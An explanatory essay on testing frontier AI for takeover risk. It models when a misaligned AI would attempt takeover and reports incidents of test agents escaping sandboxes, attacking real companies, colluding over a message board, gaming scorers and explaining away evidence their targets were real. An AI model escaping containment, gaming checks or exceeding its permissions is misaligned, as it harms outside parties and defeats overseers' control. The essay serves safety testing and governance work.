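Now suppose a company tricks one copy into overestimating its chance of success by 5 percentage points. On day 18, this copy acts because it believes its chance is 23%, when it is really 18%. If the company contains it, the developers have learned about the AI's intentions five days early. In general, if the AI acts at a threshold of *T* and testers can raise its estimate by *b* points, it will make its attempt when its real chance is *T* − *b*.

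This trick is only useful if the AI will act on a low estimated chance of success. If it waits until it is 99% sure, the trick produces an attempt whose real chance of success is 94%, so the company would almost certainly lose the test.

A simple calculation suggests what could make the threshold high. Suppose that the AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at −10, and waiting at 15. If its chance of success is *p*, it should act when

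100*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 15,

which means when *p* is above about 23%. Now suppose that it expects a successor with the same goals to succeed later, so that waiting is worth 90. The threshold rises to about 91%. Models that care about one another's success could therefore be much harder to provoke, and this is why Barak and his critics argue about whether a model would wait on behalf of its successors.

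The write-up of the threshold model lists several reasons why the plan might fail. One is that the AI may not use a threshold at all. It might, for example, put more effort into a takeover as its estimate rises, trying a little on day 1 and quite hard by day 50. That would be a terrible strategy for the AI and would help the testers, who would see the early attempts.

Even if the AI does use a threshold, nobody knows what it is. The testers probably can't measure the AI's estimate either, and the author gives only about even odds that researchers will learn to read it. Unless they can read it, the testers can't tell whether their trick worked. If the copy does nothing, it may be harmless, waiting for better odds, or unconvinced by the trick. The 5 points are also a guess about how far anyone could shift the estimate.

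The company may not know the real chance of success any better. The author expects a period in which experts can't tell whether a leading model could escape or take over if it tried, and can say only that the chance seems to be at least 1%. AI companies have already had similar trouble judging whether their models could help a novice make a biological weapon.

The test is also dangerous. An 18% chance of losing control is enormous, and the company would want to repeat the experiment. If each test independently carried that risk, the chance of losing control at least once in three tests would be 45%. The risk could be lower if the company blocked each route the AI had tried before running the next test.

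Finally, it isn't clear what the company should do with an AI that fails. Training it not to act at 23% might only raise its threshold to 26%. It would then behave well for three more days and act with a better chance of success.

Barak replies that the model leaves out the AI's other goals. If an AI tends to pursue covert aims, he expects some of them to be more modest than taking over the world and to cause visible harm much earlier. This is a fair criticism of the 23-day story, in which nothing is visible before day 23, but it doesn't apply to an AI that hides its smaller aims too.

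His other reply is that there will be many copies, so even if all of them calculate correctly, some will get caught. He makes an exception for an AI that considers getting caught infinitely bad, but says such an AI would never try to escape. This isn't quite right, because getting caught need only be finitely bad to keep every copy waiting until its estimate reaches the threshold.

Barak's point is stronger if the copies sometimes misjudge their chance of success. Suppose the real chance is 10% and the copies' estimates follow a bell curve around it, with a standard deviation of 4 points. About 580 copies in every million would then put their chance at 23% or more, high enough for them to act. The first attempt would fail nine times in ten, and that failure would be a valuable warning if the company could immediately stop the other copies. But if ten copies made independent attempts before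 the company could stop them, there would be a 65% chance that at least one succeeded. Having many copies makes an early warning more likely, but also gives the AI more chances to succeed.

### A jump of 30 points

Suppose the chance of success rises by 30 points between one model and the next, instead of by one point a day. The predecessor has a 10% chance. Testers raise its estimate to 15%, and it passes because it still does nothing. The candidate has a 40% chance, which is above the 23% threshold, so it will act without being tricked. It may do so in the first routine test, or even during training, before the company has put extra security in place.

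The trick gives an early warning only when the real chance is between 18% and 23%. Even the tricked copy does nothing below that range, and all the copies act above it. An AI that improves by one percentage point a day spends five days in the range. An AI that improves by 30 points at once skips it, because if the predecessor was below 18%, the candidate is somewhere between 30% and 48%.

With a threshold of 99%, the test can also give a reassuring result after the jump. If the chance of a successful takeover rises from 60% to 90%, the models are tricked into estimating 65% and 95%. Both estimates are below the threshold, so both models pass, although the second would probably succeed if it tried. The developer would see the same result from a model that had no wish to take over.

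Testers could trick the predecessor into overestimating its chance of success by a larger amount before building the candidate. An extra 13 points would have made the predecessor act when its real chance was only 10%. But testers may not be able to shift its estimate that far, and a jump could change the threshold as well as the chance of success. If the candidate's threshold were 60%, for example, an experiment on the predecessor would have measured the wrong threshold.

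A model could also misjudge its own abilities after a jump, particularly if most of what it has read about AI describes weaker systems. Suppose the candidate has a 40% chance but estimates it at 10%. The testers raise its estimate to 15%, and it passes. Once in use, it might learn how capable it is, perhaps by reading records of what other copies have achieved. Its estimate could then rise above 23% without any retraining.

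### What can change after release

No test before release can rule out changes that depend on what happens afterwards. So far, companies have mostly limited this problem by keeping a released model's weights fixed, so users can give the model new information without changing them. A developer that retrains the model can test the new version before releasing it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains how *continual learning*, in which a model updates its weights while people are using it, would change this. Companies have reason to want continual learning, because a coding assistant with fixed weights may make the same mistake in a customer's code every day, however often the customer corrects it.

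An assistant that learns from what satisfies its users may gradually become easier to persuade, even if nobody attacks it. For example, when it refuses to write a hacking tool, a user may explain that they test security for a living, and many people who push back like this are telling the truth. The assistant could also pick up hacking techniques from security researchers who use it legitimately. New learning can overwrite safety training too, because the weights that contain it aren't separate from the rest.

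A failure rate measured before release would then become less accurate over time. If the real rate rose by 10% a week, it would be about 12 times as high after six months. Testing the assistant continually would help, but running more tests before release wouldn't. If the assistant also learned from the continual tests, it might learn to pass them instead of becoming safer.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests automatically retesting a model once it has drifted a set amount from the version that testers approved. The developer would also log what the model learned. Nobody has yet developed a reliable measure of drift for this purpose. In January 2026, the initiative thought that continual learning at scale in leading models was still fairly far off, at least by AI standards.

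Harmful behaviour can also spread between copies of a model without any change to its weights. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that this is the most plausible way for current models to become consistently hostile to their developers, though still quite unlikely. A model might start with harmless motives and pass its tests honestly, but then one copy working on an unusually ambitious job might adopt a dangerous goal and spread it to other copies.

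One copy of the model could influence others by leaving instructions or examples in code that they read. A more capable copy might break into the company's systems and alter other copies' instructions, their memory files or the servers that run them. In a milder, public case, xAI's Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X for a period. Redwood Research regards this as a strange trait spreading during use.

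A dangerous goal might arise only in rare situations that occur only in real use, so tests before release could easily miss it. The model wouldn't have to fool anyone during testing, so this might require less skill than hiding a harmful goal throughout training.

Small improvements in a model could greatly increase how far a goal spreads. If each affected copy passes the goal to an average of 0.9 others before someone stops it, one case will lead to about ten in total, and then the spread will die out. If the average is 1.1, each round will add more cases than the last, and the fiftieth will add more than 100. Slightly better hacking or concealment could be enough to raise the average from 0.9 to 1.1.

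A predecessor's clean record is weak evidence about a model that follows a capability jump. Redwood Research finds it somewhat reasonable to argue that the next model won't spread harmful goals because earlier ones didn't, but only if the earlier deployments resemble the next one. The argument becomes notably weaker as capabilities rise.

Anthropic discussed this kind of spread in its risk report on Claude Mythos and judged that the model wasn't good enough at making and secretly carrying out long-term plans. Redwood largely agrees, but expects these limits to disappear soon. It found no discussion of such spread in the reports on Google's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Meta's Muse Spark. Redwood suggests that developers continue auditing their models' motives during use and add controls designed to stop one copy from influencing others.

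## In what order should the tests be run when testing can itself cause harm?

A model can do harm before its release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each reported that agents in their tests of hacking ability had acted against real people or companies. All three had switched off safeguards that protect the public to measure what the models could do, and were relying on the barriers around the models instead.

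### Three tests that reached real systems

OpenAI was running the ExploitGym hacking exercises on several models. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. But the sandboxes could reach a shared service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws in the service, got online and broke into Hugging Face, where they hoped to find the answers to the exercises. They obtained limited private data and credentials for some of the company's systems. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

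The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them used the shared service to leave each other messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they found a way to cheat on every exercise within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. The effort was wasted because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't run the check they were trying to get past.

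OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but, according to OpenAI's technical report, advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. OpenAI closed the holes it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning but wasn't using them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

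OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which models attacked real organisations while looking for a piece of text hidden on a fictional network. The models could reach the internet without breaking out of anything, because Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests had misunderstood each other and left it connected. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access.

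Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database belonging to a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic at first blamed the faulty setup more than the models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the internet was real. When researchers replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with stronger signs that its surroundings were real, it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it carried on in most replays. Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. Nothing in its audits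 before release had indicated misbehaviour this severe.

AISI deliberately allowed internet access in the exercise in which Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's project. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff shut everything down within an hour. The project's maintainer had refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

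### Why testers leave gaps

AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. A judgement that a sealed sandbox is secure can become outdated in the same way. OpenAI describes an internal model that took about an hour to find a flaw in its sandbox, then published its work on GitHub. Earlier models had failed to find a flaw and given up, which is partly why the sandbox had seemed secure.

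Testers could make a sandbox safer by removing everything a model might misuse, but most of the gaps served a purpose. OpenAI's agents needed to install software, as a programmer would, and AISI wanted its agents to have the access a human attacker has. Without such access, a test may underestimate what the model can do, or the model may recognise that it is being tested.

Testers also have a financial reason to use real systems. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes how the testing company EquiStamp was asked to build a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished flaws. Its chief executive said that buying one such flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000. An AI company told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheap and realistic, but it would make the owners of the searched systems part of the experiment.

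A test that is harder than deployment is informative because it triggers faults more often, which also makes it riskier to run. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. Testing without them can therefore give an acceleration factor k of over 100 for this fault.

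Suppose a candidate would try to break out in one ordinary job in 10,000, and the test raises this to one in 100. In 1,000 trials, the testers should expect about ten attempts. If the sandbox stops 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If the candidate is skilled enough that the same sandbox stops only 80%, the chance is about 86%. Containment that was adequate for the predecessor is then inadequate for the candidate, even though the test is no harsher.

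Telling a model that its surroundings are fake doesn't contain it either, and in Anthropic's tests this may have made matters worse. The models had been told that they had no internet access, which they could use to justify treating real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic now wants prompts to instruct models not to use the internet, for example, rather than claim that they have no access. An instruction still applies if the testers have made a mistake.

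Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This is a reason to learn as much as possible about a new model before running tests that need a strong barrier.

### Starting with almost no access

*Phased testing*, proposed in a LessWrong post alongside a story about GPT-6 escaping, starts with tests in which the model can affect almost nothing. The developer lets the model do more only if the results aren't alarming. In the post's example of a first test, the model answers 100 hard multiple-choice questions and can output only A, B, C or D.

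Suppose a company is training a model called Heron. Its predecessor scored 40 out of 100 on such questions, and the trend suggests that Heron will finish at about 45. Every two days, the company saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the partly trained model, and gives it 100 new questions. The 100 answers together contain only 200 bits of information, about as much as 25 typed characters, so Heron has very little room to manipulate anyone or attack anything.

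The company decides in advance to stop if a checkpoint scores 60 or more. An on-trend model, with a true rate of 45%, would score that high only about once in 500 tests. A model with a true rate of 70% would do so about 99% of the time. Setting the limit beforehand matters because people who want to continue will find reasons to discount a high score once they have seen it.

Frequent tests can also make a jump smaller. If one checkpoint scores 44 and the next, two days later, scores 68, the company has a copy from just before the gain. It might then retrain from that copy more slowly and test every few hours. If the ability appears gradually between the two checkpoints, the testers will get intermediate models they would otherwise have lacked.

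Anthropic has gone back to an earlier checkpoint, though not because of a capability jump. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in February it discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards, and changed the training tasks before continuing. A plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog would make this routine. The developer would look for the cause of any warning sign, rewind as far as necessary and try again, then change its plans if the same failure kept recurring.

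A developer who keeps retraining and retesting may pass a bad model by luck. If a test catches a flaw 90% of the time, and the developer retrains and retests five times without fixing it, there is a 41% chance that at least one of those tests misses it. The stopping rule should therefore limit the number of retries or require stronger evidence after each one. The developer also has to keep old checkpoints secure, since METR points out that even storing a powerful model's weights can be dangerous if someone might steal them.

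Phasing only the tests leaves a gap, because models now use tools during training too. In May, agents that OpenAI was training were already getting around its internet restrictions. When Heron scores 68, the company therefore has to stop any training that lets the model run programs, as well as the more demanding tests.

Next, the company gives Heron tests that need longer answers but no tools. Heron might look for flaws in code shown to it as text or describe how it would attack an imaginary network. Nobody runs what it writes, and only a few people read it, because a persuasive model could try to manipulate its readers. The company uses the results to decide how strong the later barriers must be. If Heron finds serious flaws in software like that used in the company's sandbox, engineers should strengthen the sandbox before Heron is put in it.

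The phased-testing proposal lists two weaknesses. A sandbagging model would pass the early tests, and a vastly superhuman one might escape even a very narrow test. The early tests are still worthwhile for a smaller jump, partly because they take little extra work. Many developers could do most of phased testing by reordering their existing tests and adding alarms for high scores.

### Simulated tools before real ones

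If Heron's written answers don't rule out further testing, the company can give it simulated tools, so that nothing it does reaches a real system. Heron starts with ordinary jobs, and the company checks whether it tries to go outside its permissions to complete any of them. The testers make the scenarios harder only after this check.

It makes sense to set impossible tasks at this stage. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each task can be solved before they run it, because agents often look for other ways to finish a task they can't solve. But a red team wants to see this behaviour, and with simulated tools it can set an impossible task without putting anyone else at risk.

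After the incidents, Anthropic devised a simulated exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in it roughly 80% of the time, versus roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Running it earlier would have given Anthropic a clear warning. However, the newer models attacked only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. AISI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra had the same limitation.

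The company could decide that if Heron attacks a forbidden target unprompted even once, it will get no access to real tools until researchers understand the cause. Heron should then have to pass scenarios that nobody used in fixing the problem. If it passes only the old ones, it may just have learned to recognise them.

After a clean result in simulation, Heron can use real programs on a sealed computer, but the testers have to check the seal first. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without an internet connection. Ideally, the test runs inside a second sandbox, and the testers tell the model to stop and report if it gets out of the first. This matches the containment to the candidate's abilities rather than its predecessor's. The test still depends on the candidate trying hard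 and reporting honestly, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that the sandbox is secure.

The testers should then start with a few closely watched runs. At AISI, 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unsanctioned actions. If the runs were independent, a pilot of ten would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one such run. A pilot would have been much less useful to Anthropic, whose first review found only six such runs among 141,006. Anthropic needed to check directly that the internet was disconnected, rather than rely on test runs to reveal a connection.

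Monitoring has to work during the run and shouldn't depend only on the model's explanations. Anthropic tried some of its new monitors on the old transcripts. Those that checked for sabotage and recklessness after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that watched only network traffic couldn't have been affected by that reasoning. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught the behaviour.

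### Deciding when to stop

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had evidence of strange behaviour but decided to let the test continue. Under the company's new rule, when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, the people it notifies are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Thirty minutes would have been enough in July, when about three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the intrusion into Hugging Face. It could be far too long for a faster model. One agent in the incident gave another a six-minute deadline. OpenAI is working on tools that end a test automatically if nobody responds, which seems the safer default for a model whose capabilities have just jumped.

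The people with authority to stop a test also need to know what others have seen. According to OpenAI, the leaders who responded to the July outage did not know about the message board or its significance, although another team had seen agents using it in May. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Restarting a test needs at least as much care as stopping it. OpenAI had stopped its hacking tests and patched its systems before resuming the tests on 7 July, but it had patched only the flaws it knew about.

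If Heron passes on the sealed computer, a few employees can start using it for real work. They might first let it read files but not change them, then allow changes that they can undo. The company could limit Heron to 50 jobs a day and stop if it goes outside its permissions even once. After 60 days at that limit without a failure, Heron would have completed 3,000 jobs, and by the rule of three its failure rate would be no more than about 0.1%.

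Opening Heron to everyone at that point would be a mistake. By the same rule, the *m* jobs that follow *n* clean ones could contain up to about 3*m*/*n* failures on average. To keep that upper bound at or below 0.3, each new batch must be no more than a tenth of the total so far. Going from 3,000 jobs to 300,000 would then take nearly 50 batches. Most companies wouldn't accept that, so they also have to limit the damage that one failure can do, for example by having a person approve anything irreversible.

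### Time to test

Each step in this sequence depends on the one before, so testers can't run them in parallel. If each of five steps takes four working days, the sequence takes 20, not counting time to fix problems. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks. METR had about four weeks with GPT-5 before its release in 2025, but only ten business days to test the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026.

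Other outside testers get less time and access. In July 2026, some told Axios that they now had days to test a model instead of weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers, and usage limits prevent large tests. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. An outside tester who finds something alarming can tell the company but generally cannot make it stop.

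More time before public release would help with only some of these dangers. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was never going to be released, so a test scheduled around a release date would not have covered it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release unless the company also delays development and internal use.

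A November 2026 proposal called for a fixed wait before internal use. Its main advantage is that the people in a hurry to use a model wouldn't decide how long to test it. But the same number of days may be too many for a routine update and too few for a model like Heron. The company could combine a minimum wait with the steps described here, so that it can't start using the model early or just because the time is up. Even then, the wait would have to cover training with tools, or it would begin too late.

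### Who decides?

AI companies mostly make these decisions themselves. OpenAI's governance framework applies its severe-risk assessment process to models it has released, but to internal models only in some cases. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* found that US state law adds few requirements. California requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but sets no minimum standard. One legal commentator thought even the Hugging Face incident might not be reportable under the state laws.

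In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A stopping rule for a capability jump would then depend partly on competitors' progress, which has nothing to do with whether the model is safe. Anthropic can reply that a pause by one company achieves little if a less careful one takes the lead. That is a serious argument about the race as a whole, but the next test of the model would be no less dangerous.

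Both companies paused some work after the incidents. Anthropic stopped external hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and halted its riskier training tasks for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models. It also held back its largest planned training run while it used smaller ones to check its safeguards and the models' behaviour. These pauses show that companies can stop when they want to, but they came after harm to outsiders, and the companies decided for themselves when to resume.

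In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context. For training, that context would be the next stretch of the run, including any tools the model has during it. Heron's original safety case might have relied on the model being too weak to escape from its sandbox. A score of 68 would invalidate that argument, and the company would have to make a new one before continuing the run. This would rightly put the burden of proof on the company, but a company that judges its own safety case can still approve a weak one.

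### What the results changed

Test results have affected how companies release models. OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It still released Astra in September 2026, first to a limited group of organisations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. OpenAI also required its strictest security for internal work involving Astra, and a significant number of projects stayed paused until they could meet that requirement.

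With Astra, OpenAI responded to a dangerous capability by adding safeguards and restricting access. This is reasonable if the safeguards hold and the model can be trusted to respect its limits. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because internal tests of how it tended to behave found that it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

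Cancelling a public release doesn't necessarily stop internal use or further training. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI withdrew an internal model that published its work on GitHub, and Transformer reports that the company returned it to internal use after improving its safeguards. Work on the Astra line also continued, and AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by the start of December.
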